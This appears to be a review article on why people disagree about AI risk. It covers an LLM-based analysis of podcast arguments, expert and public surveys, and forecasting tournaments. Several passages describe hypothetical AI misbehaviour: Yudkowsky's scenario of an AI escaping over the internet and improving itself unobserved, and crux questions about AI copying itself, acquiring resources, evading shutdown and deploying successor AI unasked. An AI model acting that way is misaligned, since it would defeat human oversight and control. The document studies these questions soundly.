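The researchers used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two they could not obtain. Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, then separately listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two lists with the summary and wrote the final version. The researchers divided the later steps among the same three models in the same way.

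The models labelled each premise as a definition, present fact, forecast, causal claim or value. They linked the premises with three symbols:

- **+** joins premises that work together.
- **⇒** shows that one claim leads to another.
- **^** attaches a value judgement to a claim.

Suppose a guest says that AI will soon write most software (A), that companies will then need fewer programmers (B), and that as a result many programmers will lose their jobs (C), which would be terrible (D). The models would write this as A + B ⇒ C, then C ^ D.

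People rarely state everything they assume, so the models also added any premise a guest's argument needed to make sense. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one added premise. Guests left 5% of their forecasts and 9% of their facts unstated, compared with 42.5% of their value judgements and 39.7% of their definitions.

This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, which the models sorted by topic and marked optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. On existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The researchers paired each of these optimistic conclusions with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 9,182 pairs.

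For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if so, dropped the pair, which left 7,526. They then identified divergences, where a claim in one argument is incompatible with a claim in the other. Finally, they checked whether each divergence would disappear if the two guests settled a different one, and classed it as a root divergence if it would remain. The models found 19,499 divergences about existential risk, of which they classed 12,761 as roots.

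People who mention many facts have more facts to disagree about, so the researchers compared each kind's share of the roots with its share of the premises instead of only counting roots. If two guests use ten premises between them and four are facts, the baseline for factual disagreements is 40%.

### What divides optimists and pessimists about existential risk

| Kind of premise | Share of roots | Baseline | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
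|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots but only 39% of the premises. The thousands of pairs come from just 193 conclusions, each used many times, so the researchers drew 2,000 random samples of the conclusions and recalculated the differences for each sample. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results. If it excludes zero, the difference probably does not depend on a few unusual conclusions.

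The finding that values are rarely the root of a disagreement is the least secure. Values account for 16.1% of all divergences, almost exactly their baseline. They are scarce only among the roots, because the models classify many value disagreements as following from something else. This is often reasonable, since a guest who expects AI to kill everyone will call it reckless to build AI quickly, and might stop saying so if their forecast changed. But the finding depends on how the models determine which disagreements come first.

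On any given topic, optimists and pessimists also used about the same mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. At least on this podcast, neither side relied much more than the other on evidence or on morality.

### Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy

The researchers illustrate their method with Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Using the models, the researchers identified seven points on which the two men diverge.

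| | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI will keep improving, modify itself and encounter malicious people | Forecast | Root |
| 2 | Good AI systems can fight rogue ones | Existential risks allow no second chance | Causal | Root |
| 3 | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | Existential risks allow no second chance | Factual | Root |
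| 4 | Developers can add safeguards as AI improves | Safety would take software with no bugs for a hundred years or more | Causal | Follows from 1 |
| 5 | Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Checking a program can never give complete certainty | Factual | Follows from 1 |
| 6 | Making AI better also makes it safer | AI that modifies itself can hide parts of its code elsewhere | Causal | Follows from 1 |
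| 7 | AI is like the jet engine, which engineers made safe by refining it | Safe AI is like a perpetual motion machine | Causal | Follows from 1 |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not disagree about values, because both consider extinction unacceptable. They reduce the dispute to three researchable questions: whether AI will develop slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could repair the damage done by bad ones, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about a risk that allows no second chance.

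These are good questions, but parts of the models' analysis are doubtful. The two claims in the first row are compatible, since AI could improve gradually for decades and still eventually modify itself. Settling that row also might not settle the four that supposedly follow from it. Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still say that flawless software is impossible, because his argument doesn't depend on speed. The second and third roots both depend on his claim about second chances, so they may be one disagreement counted twice.

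Yampolskiy's conclusion that AI will never be perfectly safe may be compatible with LeCun's conclusion that the risk is manageable. People similarly think that nobody can guarantee the safety of a flight, but that flying is safe enough. If the conclusions are compatible, they arguably fail the researchers' own test for a disagreement. The two men may instead differ over how large a chance of extinction is tolerable, which is partly a question of values.

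A second pair disagrees about what counts as evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that warnings about existential risk are untestable and self-contradictory. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific scenario in which an AI system finds security flaws, escapes over the internet and improves itself unobserved. The models' output gives two roots for the disagreement, whether such warnings are testable and whether the escape scenario makes sense. The researchers acknowledge that none of the five kinds of premise covers disputes about what makes evidence good enough.

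### Jobs and relationships

The researchers repeated the analysis on smaller samples from two other debates, one about jobs and one about AI's effect on human relationships. The jobs sample had 66 optimistic and 36 pessimistic conclusions, which produced 833 pairs with at least one divergence. The relationships sample had 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, which produced 255 such pairs.

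| Kind of premise | Jobs: roots (baseline) | 95% interval for the difference | Relationships: roots (baseline) | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 37.8% (29.0%) | +0.4 to +17.3 | 42.3% (24.0%) | +3.3 to +33.5 |
| Forecasts | 47.8% (18.9%) | +18.4 to +40.2 | 10.7% (12.1%) | −7.9 to +7.0 |
| Present facts | 7.5% (33.8%) | −32.8 to −21.1 | 6.9% (34.2%) | −32.6 to −21.4 |
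| Values | 6.7% (15.8%) | −12.5 to −4.9 | 29.6% (25.6%) | −8.8 to +17.2 |
| Definitions | 0.2% (2.5%) | −4.0 to −0.7 | 10.4% (4.1%) | −1.1 to +16.7 |

Nearly half of the roots in the jobs debate are forecasts. For example, the economist Paul Krugman denied that robots were taking everyone's jobs, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee expected modest job losses for five years and rapid losses after that. The models found two roots in this disagreement: whether AI was already replacing many workers, and whether it would do so later. Statistics can settle the first question, but we will have to wait to settle much of the second.

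Other disputes about jobs are harder to resolve. Sam Altman and Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but two of the four roots of their disagreement are about values. They disagree about whether the change is good on balance, and whether it calls for urgent action to help those it harms even if it helps people on average.

In the relationship debate, the researchers compare Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with Replika made users feel better immediately. Huberman worried about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human contact. The models found three divergences and classed all three as disagreements about values, but each involves at least one premise the models inferred. The two guests were also discussing different things, and someone could easily want both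 AI company for lonely people and no fake profiles on dating apps.

Koçak and colleagues call the relationship debate "different in kind" because values and definitions play a larger part in it. Their data support this only weakly, since the intervals for values and definitions both include zero and causal claims are still the largest group of roots. The evidence that forecasts matter less in this debate is stronger, because the interval for forecasts lies entirely below those for the other two debates.

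The sides in this debate often don't contradict each other. The models found a real conflict in only 26% of the optimist–pessimist pairs, compared with 82% for existential risk. For example, an optimist may be talking about robots that look after elderly people while a pessimist is talking about companies that manipulate children.

### How far to trust the transcript study

The transcripts all come from one podcast, for which Fridman chooses the guests and the questions, and the conversations tend to be about science and technology. A study of parliamentary debates or protest speeches might find more conflict over values. The recordings also cover eight years, so some guests may disagree simply because one spoke before ChatGPT existed and the other after.

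Two doctoral students checked part of the work by extracting arguments from 30 summaries themselves and then reviewing the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, the researchers had a new version, and both students fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same 30 summaries. They found nothing that the models had made up.

This is reassuring about the extraction, but the students compared the arguments with summaries that the models had written, not with the original conversations. They also didn't check the divergences or the roots, which produce the main results. The best evidence that these are reliable is how often the models agreed with each other. In the existential risk debate, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74% of the time, and placed it at the same point in the arguments 60% of the time. Both agreed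 with the final decision about what was a root in 72.5% of cases. That is fairly good for a difficult task, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The study may have found so few factual disagreements because the guests in most pairs never debated each other. Eight of LeCun's 15 premises don't appear in any divergence with Yampolskiy, and five of those eight are factual claims. One is that language models give little help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Biological weapons don't come up in Yampolskiy's argument, so the models had nothing to compare this claim with, though he might have disputed it in a real conversation. Factual claims are often about narrow subjects that only one guest brings up, whereas nearly everyone has a view on how quickly AI will improve. A low share of factual disagreements is therefore weak evidence that people agree about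 the facts.

The researchers could ask the guests whether they recognise the roots as their own, but have not reported doing so. They cite some outside support from a long collaboration between worried experts and sceptical forecasters, which also found few conflicts over values.

### Disagreements among pessimists

The study also compares only optimists with pessimists, so it can't explain why two people who both fear AI want opposite policies. If Eli Lifland and Dario Amodei had both warned on the podcast about losing control of AI, the researchers would not have paired their warnings.

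Their list of causal arguments gives some idea of how pessimists differ. The models sorted the pessimistic arguments about existential risk into 32 groups. In the largest, with 14 arguments from 12 guests, a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity. In another, with seven arguments, a government or company uses AI to control everyone else. In a third, with three, AI helps malicious people cause a catastrophe. Someone who fears that AI will be used for control might oppose the powerful regulator that someone who fears a superintelligence considers essential.

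The researchers could use the same method to compare pessimists with each other. The 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk make 5,565 possible pairs, including some from the same guest. Since most of these guests already agree that AI is dangerous, the researchers would need to look for conflicts between policies rather than differences in how worried the guests are.

### What AI experts believe about control

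A survey can put the same statements to everyone, which avoids the problem of podcast guests who never address each other's points. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
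|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
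| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

(Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

Field describes two views of AI. People who see it as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. The first group generally wants AGI sooner.

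These are tendencies, not two separate camps. Field found that the answers were correlated, which can happen even if most people are somewhere in the middle. Of the respondents, 77% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that people overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both, provided the same people answered both questions. The two answers are compatible, since a person might think the risk of catastrophe is 2%, find that worrying, and consider Yampolskiy's 99.9% absurd.

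The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, perhaps because they already cared about the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. There may have been only seven safety researchers, since all nine of their averages are consistent with a group of that size. The large gap between them and everyone else therefore rests on very few people, though it is in the expected direction.

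Field also suggests that experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

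Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that more information would persuade sceptics. Each participant read one of four passages: three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Afterwards, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. However, a short passage gives readers little information, and only 87 people reached this stage of the study.

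### Forecasts by AI staff, experts and the public

The clearest example of people who agree about the present and disagree about the future comes from the AI company Anthropic, which surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had similar opinions about what AI can do now. But 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers said 28% of theirs.

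In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to agree on how AI doing more work would affect unemployment but disagree on how much work it will do. The podcast guests also disagreed about the effects on employment, including whether new jobs would replace the old ones.

The groups did report different experiences of AI at work. Among members of the public who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since much of the work at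 an AI company is programming, which AI does well. If so, the disagreement is partly about whether AI will soon save other workers as much time as it saves programmers.

Anthropic's staff also have reasons to be optimistic about AI's abilities. They chose to work there, and many will benefit financially if the company succeeds. But they may know about new models before the public does.

Outside experts expect slower progress, although they were asked about a higher bar. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that could beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it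 by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, was 2047.

Someone could accept both this forecast and the one by Anthropic's staff, because AI might make a great scientific discovery by 2030 and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher in 2045. People who cite the two dates as opposing views may be disagreeing about a definition.

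The experts may also have been too cautious. The institute asked them to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median prediction was 3.4 hours, and the record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

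Averages like these don't show how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in an earlier set of the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if every expert adopted the same forecast, a great deal of uncertainty would remain, and people could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

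People with different forecasts can also want similar things. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more personal control over it and worried that regulation would be too weak. Pew surveyed the public in August 2024, so opinions may have changed since.

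### What voters choose when a poll makes them choose

Most people tell pollsters they want AI to be safe, so surveys are more useful when they make people choose between policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that gave 1,007 likely American voters such choices.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
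| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Voters as a group therefore put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Campaigners can honestly report that most voters support a ban, and their opponents that most reject one, because the result depends on the alternative offered. The institute found the same effect with data centres. 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no special rules for AI, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with safety rules and help for workers.

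The institute describes its research as independent, but its wording probably helped the standards option. That option promised to stop AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, while the option of no regulation made users responsible for anything illegal. The institute attached objections to most of the choices, but not to the one behind its most striking result, that 86% of voters want a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful AI. Few people would reject such a switch without being told its drawbacks or whether it was possible. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join, so the stated 4.2-point margin of error may be too small.

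Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans at the end of 2025 and found that over 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Anthropic has an interest in the subject and supports some regulation, so its survey is not a neutral check. A "role" could also mean anything from a warning label to a ban. The most common fear, held by about 64%, was that people would lose their jobs to AI, and many respondents might support a law on AI without having thought about superintelligence at all.

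The AI Policy Institute also found that 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Yet 66% preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% gave both answers. Some may have thought standards would be enough to keep AI under control, and others may have thought AI could become more powerful without becoming smarter than people. Campaigners for a ban and companies that prefer standards could therefore both cite the 82%.

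## What happened when worried experts and sceptical forecasters worked together

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects that, unlike surveys, had people who disagreed about AI risk respond to each other's arguments. The discussions lasted weeks or months, and the institute recorded participants' forecasts along the way. Hardly anyone's forecast changed much, but in the second project the institute did learn what each side would need to see to change its mind.

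### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants worked through four stages designed to reward accurate forecasts and written explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

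Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a bonus for it, so the organisers also paid people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had helped develop this approach in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022).

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

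Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. The difference between their short-term and long-term forecasts can also be explained without this bias, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities would make the same forecasts.

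Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and usually waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions, because comment threads seemed a poor place to change anyone's mind.

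The experts were also an unusual group. A commenter noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect who was willing to spend months on the tournament.

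### How their forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
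|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Results on the other questions don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. Experts seem to have expected technology in general to advance faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

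Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. We therefore can't yet tell from the tournament whose long-run forecasts to trust.

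### Eight weeks of collaboration

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact between them. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views design and carry out together to test where and why they differ. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, an article on the project, appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

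The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

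Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in when the online discussion turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra work because the organisers gave them essays making the case for worry and three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The worried group got no equivalent introduction to the case for scepticism, so the project tested whether sceptics would change their minds better than it tested whether worried participants would.

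Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. AI that seized power permanently but left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
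|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were paying attention. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought AI more likely to take over without causing a catastrophe of the defined kind, and one gave no reason. So at most three people lowered their forecasts because of something they heard in the project. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, and the group's average fell slightly even though its median rose.

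The two groups also disagreed when the question allowed for survivors. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median worried participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

### Measuring a crux

In double crux, two people look for a claim that would change both their minds. The participants looked for something weaker, a question that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their forecasts about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for participants to forecast in ten minutes each, and asked them to spend about an hour on each of four.

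For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated two scores.

**Value of information** is how much a person expects their forecast to change when they learn the answer to another question. A question about a shocking event has low value of information if the person is nearly sure the event won't happen. In the study's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She will raise her estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't.

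The score uses logarithms, which give changes between very small probabilities more weight than subtraction would. By subtraction, going from 15% to 18% is 30 times as big a change as going from 0.1% to 0.2%, but on this score it is only about nine times as big. If *p* is the present forecast and *x* the new one, the size of the change is:

x × log(x ÷ p) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x) ÷ (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. For Alice it is 0.0045, using logarithms to base 10. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so this question is worth about 2% of the maximum, which is about as good as the worried group's best questions.

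Many questions scored zero. For example, in the data published by the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Eve's estimate of the risk from AI is 3% whether or not such an attack happens.

**Value of discrimination** is how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the answer. It is negative if they expect to disagree more. The measure asks how much each person would gain, in forecasting score, by adopting the other's view if the other were right. If their forecasts are *p* and *q*, the two gains add up to:

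(p − q) × (log of p's odds − log of q's odds)

To calculate the expected disagreement afterwards, the researchers need a single probability for the event, but the two people usually disagree about that too. The researchers therefore combine the two estimates by multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a worried person gives some event a 0.4 chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.40 if it happens and 0.10 if it doesn't, so their overall risk estimate is 0.22. A sceptic gives the event a 0.1 chance and puts the risk at 0.03 if it happens and 0.001 if it doesn't, so their overall estimate is about 0.004.

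| | Worried | Sceptic | Gap by subtraction | Gap by the study's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0.216 | 0.92 |
| The event happens | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.47 |
| Expected afterwards | | | 0.167 | 0.61 |
| Expected fall | | | 23% | 34% |

The last column uses natural logarithms, but the percentage is the same with any base. The subtraction column uses the simple average of the two probabilities for the event, 0.25. The study's method gives 0.21.

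If the event happens, the gap widens on both measures. The same evidence makes both people more worried, but the worried person's estimate rises by more percentage points. Alarming evidence may therefore not bring the two sides together.

Ratios give the opposite picture, so whether evidence has narrowed a disagreement can depend on how one measures it. The worried person's estimate is now 56 times the sceptic's. That ratio will fall to 13 if the event happens and rise to 100 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the sceptic also changes their mind more by this measure, since their estimate rises nearly eightfold while the worried person's less than doubles.

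The two people also disagree about how useful the question is. The gap between them, measured by subtraction, should shrink by 4% using the worried person's probability for the event and by 42% using the sceptic's. Each expects most of the change to come from the other. The worried person thinks the event is quite likely and expects it to alarm the sceptic, while the sceptic expects that it won't happen and that the worried person will then calm down.

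This hypothetical question would be worth about 12% of the maximum to the worried person and 19% to the sceptic. The real participants found no question worth as much to either group as a whole.

### The best and worst cruxes

The table lists some of the questions with their median answers. The last column shows the median expected change in disagreement across all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. A minus sign means the pair expects to disagree less.

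| By 2030 | Chance: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% | −5.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% | −2.1% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% | −1.6% |
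| International agreements halt AI development for at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% | +1.5% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | +2.0% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% | +10.3% |

(The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always fit together.)

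The best crux was whether the organisation METR or a similar group would find the three abilities in its tests. For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The middle pair was a sceptic with the alias Blake, at 0.2%, and a worried participant called Yael, at 22.9%. Their gap of 22.7 percentage points would grow to about 30 if testers found the abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't. They expected to agree more mainly because Yael would worry less if several years passed without the abilities appearing.

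Rosenberg and colleagues convert the 5.4% fall to 1.2 percentage points by applying it to the original gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a similarly small fall of about one point.

The sceptics could hardly have expected to change their forecasts much. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The participants were also looking for events within seven years that would settle a question about the next 77 years.

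The worried group learned most from questions about alignment and the people who study it, while sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether AI would seek power, for instance by interfering in an election of its own accord. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would give weight to the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reaching 5%, but would mostly ignore alignment researchers becoming less worried, which is why the question about those researchers widens the gap between the groups.

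This can be reasonable rather than tribal, because if people whose judgement you trust change their minds, something has probably happened that would persuade you too. But it makes mediation hard, since each side discounts the other's experts.

Several popular topics of public debate turned out not to be useful as cruxes. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate of the risk in response to faster American economic growth, a partisan split over AI, or a law requiring tests before release. The median worried participant put the chance of explosive growth, above 15% a year worldwide by 2070, at 43%. The median sceptic put it at 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every worried participant. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less,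 and four thought it made no difference. Some reasoned that AI useful enough to cause a boom must be fairly controllable, others that it must be powerful enough to be dangerous.

In the row about halting development, the median worried participant puts the risk at 9% in a world with agreements to halt and 22% in a world without them. Campaigners should be careful not to claim that a pause would therefore remove 13 points of risk. Most participants seem to have asked themselves what kind of world would produce such agreements, and that world is probably more cautious in other ways too.

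### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Worried median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
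| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

The two groups gave similar chances of something terrible, 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the sceptics, but the worried participants expected it within a lifetime. The median worried participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Both groups were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields. Sceptics doubted that this would be enough to displace humans, because they expected slow progress in robotics and many remaining tasks that still needed people. They also gave a one-in-five chance that people would build such AI but not use it widely.

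This is the "same long-term forecast, different near-term one" kind of partial agreement, but some of it comes from how the question was worded. The median worried participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 must therefore come from outcomes that leave most people alive. Two people can agree that AI may well go badly wrong while one is thinking of extinction and the other of widespread misery. Also, no one has a track record of forecasting the year 3000.

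Some sceptics took even their own low forecasts seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If many sceptics feel this way, the two camps may be closer on policy than their forecasts suggest.

### Why the two sides barely moved

Rosenberg and colleagues do not think the groups had simply failed to understand each other, because at the end of the project each side could list the other's best arguments. Sceptics listed the arguments that alignment is hard and that companies have reasons to be careless. Worried participants listed the arguments that killing everyone is difficult and that the case for doom is mostly theoretical.

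A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's case left out its first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because the participants kept returning to this point. Sceptics usually listed the steps that lead to extinction, multiplied their probabilities and got a small number. A worried participant called Teshi described listing what survival requires and getting a small number for that instead, so each side's method favours its own conclusion.

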